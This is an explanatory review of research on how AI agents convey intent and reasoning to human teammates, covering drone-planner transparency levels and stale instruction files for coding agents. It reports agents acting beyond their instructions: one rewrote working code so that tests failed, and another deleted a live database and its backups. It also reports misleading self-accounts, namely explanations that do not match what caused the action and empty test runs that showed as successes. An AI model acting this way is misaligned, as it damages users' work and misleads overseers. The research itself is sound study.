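| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Flying behind the ridge to the compound" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including limits and trade-offs | "The direct route has a strong headwind" |
| 3 | Expected outcomes and how uncertain they are | "Arrival in 24 minutes, or 30 if the wind shifts" |

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested these levels with people who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight at each level of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

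At the lowest level, participants saw only the basic plan. The middle level added the agent's reasoning about matters such as speed and coverage, in text and in a diagram. The highest also included statements of uncertainty, such as not knowing how fog would affect speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants accepted correct recommendations about 76 per cent of the time with the plan alone, 87 per cent with reasoning and 89 per cent with uncertainty as well. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so nearly all the improvement came from the reasoning.

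Mercado and colleagues also found that trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. This is encouraging for busy operators, since earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses.

### What reviews of the experiments find

Bhaskara compared this experiment with four others and found that showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance. The evidence for showing more than that is mixed. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, an agent recommended new routes for a convoy and gave reasons such as dense fog. Performance fell when the agent also showed how old its information was. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had created ambiguity. An operator who sees that a fog report is an hour old is left wondering whether the fog has cleared. The age of a report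 is still worth knowing, so it might be better for the agent to check for a newer report before recommending a route.

Showing uncertainty had similarly inconsistent effects. It raised trust in Mercado's experiment but not in another. It raised perceived usability in one study and lowered it in a third. Only one of the five experiments measured situation awareness, which improved when the agent showed its reasoning and predictions but not when it showed uncertainty too. Workload and response time generally didn't change. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports a similar pattern for trust in two studies, where trust rose with transparency up to a point and adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

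Barnes and colleagues are more positive. They write that in three military tasks, transparency reduced both misuse (relying on an agent that is wrong) and disuse (rejecting one that is right). Two of them helped to develop the three-level model, so they are partly assessing their own work. They also acknowledge an important limitation, which is that each trial was a separate decision about a static situation and had no effect on the next. A pilot has to read an explanation while the situation it describes is changing.

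The much larger review by Kargarnovin and colleagues found that explainability and transparency were the third most studied aspect of human-AI teams, after performance and trust. But it mainly describes what researchers have studied, so it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

### Movements that reveal a goal

An agent can also show its intent by how it moves, so people don't have to read anything. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable movement, which matches what an observer expects, from legible movement, which lets the observer infer the goal. Johnson and colleagues treat both as predictability for simplicity, but the two qualities can require different movements.

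Suppose a drone could be heading for either of two neighboring compounds, one slightly north of the other. The direct routes almost coincide for most of the way. A pilot who knows the drone is going to the northern compound will expect the direct route, so that route is predictable. But a crew member who doesn't know the destination can't work it out until the last few minutes. If the drone bears north early, its route becomes less direct but more legible.

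The rule for estimating intent from behaviour shows how much difference this can make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone is equally likely to be heading for either compound, and that 30 per cent of flights to the northern one and 5 per cent of flights to the southern one turn north early. An observer who sees the early turn should put the chance of the northern compound at 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or 86 per cent. If the drone doesn't turn early, the chance is 0.70 ÷ 1.65, or 42 per cent, so the observer has learned little.

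The detour takes extra time and fuel, and people on the ground can read the movement just as well as the crew can. The detour also works only if the observer knows the possible goals. If the drone is going to a third place that the crew member hasn't heard of, an early turn north will suggest the wrong destination. For a crew that can see a display, a label with the destination is clearer and takes less time and fuel. Legible movement is more useful when people work beside a robot and have no screen or no time to look at one.

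### Telling people only what they are missing

A plan that makes sense given the agent's information can still look foolish to the pilot, who has different information. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to deal with this. In explicable planning, the agent chooses a plan closer to what the person expects, even if it is worse by its own calculations. In model reconciliation, the agent keeps its plan and tells the person about differences between their models of the task until the plan makes sense to them too.

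Suppose the pilot wants to arrive as soon as possible and thinks the direct route takes 20 minutes and the route behind the ridge takes 26. The route planner has three facts that the pilot lacks. A headwind adds 9 minutes to the direct route, an airspace restriction adds another 3, and a tailwind takes 2 minutes off the ridge route. The planner calculates that the direct route takes 32 minutes and the ridge route 24, so it chooses the ridge route. The table shows how the choice looks to the pilot depending on which of these facts the pilot has heard.

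| What the planner tells the pilot | Direct route | Ridge route | Route that looks faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 min | 26 min | Direct |
| The restriction | 23 min | 26 min | Direct |
| The tailwind | 20 min | 24 min | Direct |
| The restriction and the tailwind | 23 min | 24 min | Direct |
| The headwind | 29 min | 26 min | Ridge |
| All three | 32 min | 24 min | Ridge |

The headwind alone is enough to explain the plan, but the other two facts together are not. The planner can therefore send "Headwind on direct route, 9 minutes" and leave out the rest. The pilot will put the ridge route's advantage at 3 minutes instead of 8 but will still agree with the choice. Learning the other two facts later won't change the pilot's mind.

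Explicable planning would mean flying the direct route and arriving 8 minutes later, which is a long delay to avoid sending one short message. If the ridge route saved only 20 seconds, the planner would do better to fly the expected route and not interrupt the pilot. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that agents, while planning, weigh the drawbacks of following the expected plan against the burden of explaining a different one.

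An agent can't directly observe what the pilot believes, so Chakraborti and colleagues consider modeling people's beliefs perhaps the hardest problem in building a robotic teammate. If the planner's records wrongly show that the pilot has already heard about the headwind, it will calculate that no explanation is needed and send none. In the cooking experiment described earlier, a robot's predictions of what people believed were often wrong. A button for asking "Why not the direct route?" would make such errors less harmful, because the question reveals what the pilot expected.

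### Explanations in a mixed team

Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, studied a situation in which people can learn very little from behaviour alone. Teammates could ask each other to take over a task, and the other could refuse. An agent might refuse because it lacked the skill, was too far away or already had too much to do. Each reason would teach the person something different, but the person can't tell which one applies because the refusals look the same.

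The researchers first simulated teams of five agents searching a ship for damage and repairing it. Some teams had a fixed division of work. In others, the agents had accurate information about each other's skills and passed repairs to whoever was better at them. Over 100 runs, sharing work this way cut the average time to finish by 46 per cent in an easy scenario and 43 per cent in a difficult one.

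They then put people in teams with two agents and analysed data from 36 participants. Each person did two jobs, the ship search and a search for victims in collapsed buildings. In one job, the agents gave reasons when they made or answered requests, and in the other they gave none. Afterwards, participants predicted what the agents would do in new situations.

Participants scored an average of 0.74 after working with agents that explained themselves and 0.59 after working with agents that didn't, where 1 was a perfect score (p = 0.030). After working with the agents that explained themselves, they also gave an average of 7.67 valid reasons for asking or accepting, compared with 4.67, and mentioned workload about twice as often. People may be able to judge a teammate's skill by watching it work, but its own estimate of its workload is harder to see.

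The explanations did not make the collaboration feel more fluent. Schadd and colleagues also conclude that the explanations did not improve the team's performance, but they base this on participants' ratings, which may miss a difference in speed. The effect on mental effort is unclear because they report no significant difference in the text, while their statistics table lists one (p = 0.012).

One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the explanations helped participants predict requests and refusals but didn't significantly improve their knowledge of who was good at what. In the simulation, the saving came from that knowledge. Participants could also see their teammates at all times, so they needed explanations less than a pilot who can't see the agents.

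### Do explanations make people follow bad advice?

A convincing reason can persuade someone to accept a wrong plan as well as a right one. The correct-acceptance rates in Mercado's experiment can't rule this out, because a person who accepted every recommendation would score 100 per cent.

The agent was right in five of every eight missions, so raising the acceptance of correct plans from 76 to 89 per cent improves about 8 decisions in every 100 (13 × 5/8). That gain would disappear if the acceptance of wrong plans also rose by about 22 percentage points. If accepting a wrong plan does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a rise of little more than 4 points would cancel the benefit. An explanation could therefore increase the number of correct decisions and still do more harm than good.

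Barnes and colleagues report that transparency reduced misuse in these experiments. The design of Mercado's experiment suggests why. The agent made errors because it didn't consider some relevant information, so a participant who saw that it had considered only speed and coverage could notice that it had left out the commander's wishes. An explanation that shows what the agent took into account can help people spot what is missing, whereas one that lists only points in favour of the plan mostly gives them reasons to agree.

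This is a weakness of model reconciliation as a safeguard. The method selects facts that make the plan seem best, and a planner with an outdated wind forecast will find them as easily as one with a current forecast. The method's short message at least gives the pilot one specific fact to check. The planner could also add the condition that would change its choice, such as "Direct is faster if the headwind adds less than 1 minute". Counting the restriction and tailwind but not the headwind, the direct route takes 23 minutes and the route behind the ridge takes 24. The condition takes a few seconds to read and shows the pilot how wrong the forecast would have to be for the direct route to be faster.

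People still have to look for the missing information. In the Mars landing study from Georgia Tech, even well-informed participants often accepted wrong advice. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues write in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) that teams do best when people actively question an AI's recommendations. They cite clinical teams that outperformed either clinicians or AI working alone when the clinicians were trained to question the AI's output and the system supplied evidence for that output. The training may matter as much as the explanation, and it has to happen before the work gets busy.

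### Reading explanations under pressure

Any explanation takes attention, and messages are most burdensome when people are short of time. Scali and Macredie point out that an agent with time to spare can explain its options and wait for a decision. Under time pressure, the agent may be able to act much faster than a person can follow its reasons, so it has to compress or omit some of them. More vehicles, people or possible actions make the problem worse, because each one adds to what the person has to understand.

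In experiments so far, transparency generally did not increase workload or response time. However, participants made one decision at a time. An operator following six agents might face six explanations at once, and new ones might arrive before the operator has read the old ones.

Chen and colleagues allow for this by making the levels optional. Bhaskara explains that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, without the reasoning. Yet in Mercado's experiment, the reasoning helped most. Leaving it out may still be right, because knowing the reason helps little if reading it makes the decision too late. But then the benefit measured in calm conditions may largely disappear in emergencies, when a pilot most needs to judge the agent well.

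Agents can explain some of their reasoning in advance. If the pilot learns before the flight that the planner always avoids strong headwinds, "headwind" is enough of an explanation later. Agents can also send explanations only when something unexpected happens, though designers have to decide what counts as unexpected. Klein and colleagues describe automation that silently compensates for ice on a wing until it has almost reached its limit, then hands control of a badly unbalanced aircraft to an unprepared crew. Alarms set at a fixed threshold, the usual remedy, tend to sound too early or too late. A steady indication of how hard the automation is working would let the crew see the trouble building, but it would also give them one more thing to monitor.

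### When the explanation isn't the real reason

The agents in Schadd's experiment followed written rules about skill, distance and workload, so designers could attach the correct reason to each refusal. Agents built on language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any action, but the process that generates the explanation may not reflect what led to the action. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact can be incomplete or misleading. People have trouble noticing this because they tend to overestimate how well they understand an explanation. Some participants in the burger-making experiment described earlier did notice that the agent's words didn't match its actions, but they could compare the two because they could watch it cook.

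A language model's explanations can still be useful. Gonzalez and colleagues describe systems that use language models to point out conflicts between goals, ask people to clarify their priorities, or argue against a proposal. These uses don't depend on the model giving a true account of itself. If an agent points out that saving fuel conflicts with arriving by noon, the pilot can judge the point on its merits, whatever caused the agent to raise it.

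Developers can test an agent's stated reason by removing the circumstance behind it. If an agent says it climbed to avoid being noticed from the ground, they can rerun the same flight in a simulator with nobody on the ground. If the agent still climbs, avoiding notice wasn't necessary for the decision. It could still have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient, such as avoiding notice and avoiding turbulence, so developers would need to remove each one separately and then both together. This takes many runs, and an operator can't do it in flight.

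During the flight, the pilot can check what an agent says it will do more easily than why. If the display reads "climbing to 3,000 metres", the altimeter will show within a minute or two whether that is true. No instrument can check a reason such as "to avoid being noticed", so the pilot can test it only indirectly, by seeing whether the agent also stays high and distant when doing so uses more fuel.

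## How does a written record of intent stay accurate over long projects with AI agents?

A written record of intent stays accurate only while somebody keeps updating it, and people often stop. Agents don't reliably make up for this. In recent experiments, coding agents often followed outdated instructions, sometimes after noticing they were outdated, and didn't correct the file.

Language-model agents can work on projects that last for weeks, often with nobody watching, whereas a drone pilot sets priorities for a flight of a few hours and can usually see whether the software has responded. The agents get much of the team's intent from files. A goal file records what the team is trying to achieve, and a specification describes one piece of work in detail. An instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains directions for coding agents, such as how to run a project's tests.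 These files are explicit in Schneider's sense because both people and agents can read and edit them.

Suppose a team's goal file contains the entry "Fill the hall for the June conference. Spend up to £5,000 on advertising." In April the hall sells out, and the team decides at a meeting to promote online tickets instead. Nobody edits the file. The next day an agent reads it and spends £1,000 advertising seats that have already sold. The agent understood the entry, which was clear but no longer described what the team wanted.

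### Three teams with shared files

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues studied three teams for Microsoft Research and found a version of this problem in each (*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, 2026).

The first was a small scientific team working with large amounts of biological data. The researchers interviewed and observed four of its members between March and June 2026. The team kept its notes, slides, data definitions and earlier work in a repository that both people and agents could use. Before an agent wrote any analysis code, it asked the team structured questions, one at a time. In one session, three people gave three different answers to the same question. Had the agent not asked, they might have discovered the disagreement only after it had built the analysis on one of those answers.

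The team wrote its decisions into specifications for the agents. But people also argued, changed their minds and made side decisions around the screen, and much of this never reached the files. When one specialist handed work to another, the code usually showed what the analysis did but not why.

The second team did machine-learning research. It set objectives every quarter, planned its work in two-week blocks and met every week. Members said they sometimes all believed they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities or success criteria differently, and often noticed only at the next meeting. Agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow. The team's presentations recorded its decisions but rarely the reasons for them, so anyone who missed a meeting had to ask a colleague.

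The third team was the authors' own. From March to October 2026 they worked in a repository they called the Assembly, which held their goals, specifications, agent instructions and a transcript of every meeting. Agents consulted the goals and specifications first. The team's thinking developed in meetings and while people worked on drafts, but the goals and specifications often stayed the same, and some became out of date. The repository could then contain several versions of what the team wanted.

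The newer thinking was often in the repository too, somewhere in 186 meeting transcripts, but people couldn't easily tell which material an agent was using. Having agents read the goals first was sensible, because goals are short and written deliberately, but this meant an old goal could count for more than last week's discussion.

### A record and its status

Lindley and colleagues conclude that teams need to separate a record, such as a goal, a plan or a role description, from its status. That status includes whether the record is still current, whether later work has replaced it and whether the team accepts it. In one of their examples, the team wrote a goal for a meeting with an engineering group, and an agent used it to help prepare a presentation. The goal was current during the preparation, but soon after the meeting it was only a historical record, even though the file had not changed.

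People can also disagree about an item's status. One researcher may think a result has been checked well enough to use, while another doesn't. A label such as "verified" can hide this disagreement. According to the paper, systems should show such differences, but people don't need to settle all of them as long as their next actions still fit together.

The paper describes the work as a cycle of building, acting, drifting and rebuilding. In the conference example, the team builds a shared understanding when it agrees to fill the hall, and the agent acts on it by buying advertising. The understanding drifts when the hall sells out and some people start thinking about online tickets. The team then has to rebuild it by agreeing on a new goal. These stages can overlap, and a team doesn't need to rebuild after every small change. Rebuilding matters most at what the paper calls consequential moments,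 when someone is about to act on a record whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work.

The three cases are good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often they happen. They are small qualitative studies, including one of the researchers' own team, and the researchers used AI to help analyse the data. The framework is based on these cases and nobody has yet tested it prospectively, so we don't know whether teams would work better if they tracked the status of their goals.

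### What agents do with outdated instructions

Experiments with coding agents give more precise evidence, though they mostly concern technical instructions rather than goals. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might call for "print", a basic command for displaying messages, after the code had moved to a more organised logging system. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then added a feature to each project.

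The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu's explanation is that the agent receives the file as an instruction but sees the code only as information returned by a tool. Developers train models to give such information less authority so that an attacker can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a document. Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code over any conflicting documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent.

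This works when the file is outdated, as it was in all 40 projects. But if a team has just decided to adopt the logging system and has updated the file first, expecting agents to convert the code gradually, the same sentence would make them keep writing "print". An agent that sees only a mismatch can't tell whether the file or the code reflects the team's current intent, so somebody has to record which one is being changed to match the other.

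*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated instructions from real projects, using 732 runs in which agents fixed bugs. One instruction was a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents given this outdated command used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but because the agents had shortened its output, the software often reported it as a success. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the repair tested nothing.

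The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run. With the outdated command, Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. The increase is small, and the researchers treat the estimate as exploratory. Another outdated instruction gave the location of some code, but agents never used it because none of the tasks required it.

Across the study, agents used an outdated path in 133 runs that had the old instruction. They told the user about it in 21 of these runs and never corrected the file. They had been asked only to fix a bug, so they didn't disobey by leaving the file alone, but the next agent would face the same problem. Correcting the instruction stopped agents from using the old path. When the instruction was deleted instead, agents still used the old path in some runs because they guessed it from the structure of the code.

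Outdated goals are probably harder to catch than outdated file paths. A missing folder eventually produces an error, and the agent can search for the new one. But if the record still lists filling a hall as a goal after the hall is full, an agent can buy more advertising and the purchase will go through without an error.

Even an updated file doesn't help if the agent relies on an earlier reading of it. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read that a shop offered free shipping on orders of at least 100. Something outside the agent's view then lowered the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent said it didn't qualify.

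### Does a correct record help?

Instruction files often add cost without making agents more successful. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar ones. The agents worked both without an instruction file and with one written by a language model. In the less familiar projects, they were also tested with the developers' own file.

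Files written by a language model slightly reduced the success rate in both sets of tasks, though the drops could easily be chance, and raised costs by 20 per cent in one set and 23 per cent in the other. The developers' files improved success by 2.4 per cent on average, which was not statistically significant, and raised costs by up to 19 per cent. They did perform significantly better than the model's files.

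The agents did respond to the files. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains the extra cost. However, overviews of a project's structure did not help them find the relevant code sooner. An agent can discover that structure by looking through the project, but it can't learn that way that the team wants to avoid a particular supplier's software. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that agents need and can't find elsewhere in the project.

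*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents. When an agent narrowly failed, it usually lacked programming skill rather than information about the project. One file, which included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With that file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about 23 per cent sooner. This result comes from only five tasks and could be chance. The whole study had at most 17 tasks per agent, too few to detect a modest benefit reliably.

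These experiments are limited evidence against recording intent. The agents received the task separately, so the file mainly supplied background and working methods. The experiments also measured success by whether the code passed its tests, and code can pass while breaking a convention the team cares about. The results show that extra background rarely makes an agent more capable, but they don't settle whether a record of priorities helps it work the way the team wants.

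### A specification for a team of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

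In some runs, a single agent built the program, while in others a manager agent divided the work among eight programming agents. The teams' programs generally missed more cases than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams.

The researchers then tried several changes to the teams. In one, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and shared it with every agent before dividing the work. In another, the manager made one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and gave it authority to change any part. This table shows the estimated increase in the share of cases caught, averaged across the models.

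| Change to the team | Increase over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Safety specification | 15.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |

The specification alone helped some models more than others. Agents that had it weren't noticeably more likely to test the complete program or discover that it was missing patients. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made each agent more cautious within its own part of the work. The safety lead helped by making one agent responsible for problems between the parts. Combining the two was also the most reliable change in a second programming task, recommending news articles, although with one model it closed only part of the gap.

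The researchers judged the teams against what a single agent would do, because nobody had stated how to trade safety against cost. A ranked list with "catch sepsis" above "limit cost" would have given the agents that information. The specification was new when the agents read it, so the experiment did not test how well such a document works after the project has changed.

### Do agents ask when something is missing?

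An agent could make up for a poor record by asking questions at the right time, but early language models rarely did. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) compared people's replies in conversations with the replies models gave at the same points. The models' replies were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, such as a clarifying question, which helps establish mutual understanding.

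Results from 2026 vary much more. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting old versions of code, and varied how precisely the instructions identified what to change. When the instruction named one exact target, the agents that acted made the right change and no others 67.9 per cent of the time. When the instruction was as vague as "the old one" and several things matched, the rate fell to 8.6 per cent.

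The agents were also almost as likely to act on a shared, live system, where a mistake would be hard to reverse, as on a contained one (64.0 compared with 65.5 per cent of runs). They asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in its maker's own software but 10.5 per cent in another program, which suggests that designers can change how often an agent asks without changing the model. The models tested were mostly small or older, so the newest ones may do better.

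Training can also help agents ask when instructions are vague. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method and tests it on a mix of complete and vague instructions. The trained agent asked questions about 85.6 per cent of the vague ones, and it correctly judged whether to ask 84 per cent of the time. Agents also ask questions in everyday use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which Claude Code stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it.

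When agents do ask questions, the answers help a lot. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs and explicitly instructed agents to question a simulated client before they started. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test in 6 per cent of the tasks when it had only the incomplete request, 49 per cent when it could also ask questions, and 75 per cent when it received the complete requirements at the start.

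The last two figures are a strong argument for writing requirements down. Asking recovered much of the missing information, but a full and current document added another 26 points. The comparison somewhat overstates the document's advantage, because real clients often don't know all their requirements at the start. Agents also gave wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the requirements that the client had already fully explained, depending on the model.

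The timing of clarification also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10 per cent of the way through a long task. Clarifying the inputs, the material the agent had to work with, stayed useful until about halfway. After that, asking led to worse results than never asking.

### Keeping the record accurate

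A written record is most useful for information that agents can't discover, such as why the team wants something or which of two goals matters more. It also helps when several people and agents need the same information, or when a wrong assumption would produce no error. A description of what is already in the project mostly adds text to read, and somebody has to update it whenever the project changes. Teams can check whether a doubtful entry helps by running a few typical tasks with and without it, as long as they look at how the agent worked as well as whether it finished.

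*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining these files like configuration, the settings that control how software runs. For an important goal, this could mean recording its status along with the goal itself. After the April meeting, the conference entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Sell online tickets for the June conference |
| Reason | The hall is full |
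| Status | Current, replaces "Fill the hall" |
| Decided | By Priya, at the meeting on 14 April |
| Check again | On 1 May, or if seats in the hall become free |

The reason is useful even to an agent that never asks a question. If 50 people cancel, an agent that handles refunds can recognise that the hall is no longer full and tell Priya. But each field takes effort to maintain and can become outdated, so this much detail is worthwhile only for goals where a mistake would have serious consequences.

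Teams should keep old versions available so that people can see which one an agent was using when it made a decision. Agents should record which version they used and reread the file before acting if it has changed. Otherwise they can repeat the free-shipping mistake. Keeping superseded goals in a separate history, rather than in the file that agents load first, would also make agents less likely to act on them.

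Software can help with review. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a program that warns an agent at the start of a session if someone has changed part of the code without updating its specification. The developer added it to a project where outdated documents had misled agents at least twice. A similar program could flag a goal if the team has discussed the subject since anyone last confirmed the goal, though it would raise some false alarms. Agents can also report conflicts. In Xu and Wu's experiment, both agents did so in all 160 runs that included the added sentence requesting it. A person should still approve changes to a goal, because an agent that edits the record freely could replace the team's intent with its own misunderstanding.

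How often to review the record depends on how quickly the goals change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a goal has a 2 per cent chance of changing on any given day. The chance that it hasn't changed is 0.98⁷, or 87 per cent, after a week, and 0.98³⁰, or 55 per cent, after 30 days. If acting on an outdated goal wastes an hour, an agent that relies on an entry last confirmed 30 days ago loses 27 minutes on average, so it should ask for confirmation if that takes two minutes. If somebody confirmed the goal yesterday, the average loss is only 1.2 minutes, so the agent should proceed without asking.

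Agents should confirm an old goal before starting a long task, when the answer can still shape the work, and again before any step that is hard to reverse. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that the second check may come too late to improve the work already done, but it can still prevent the worst mistakes. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted a company's live database and its backups.

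The agent's question needs to be specific. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how well coding agents clarify instructions, favours one precise question over ten vague ones. If the agent asks "Is the goal still current?", someone who doesn't remember which goal it means may quickly say yes. "I'm about to spend £1,000 on advertising seats in the hall. Is that still what you want?" takes a few seconds longer to read, but anyone who was at the April meeting would know to stop the spending.
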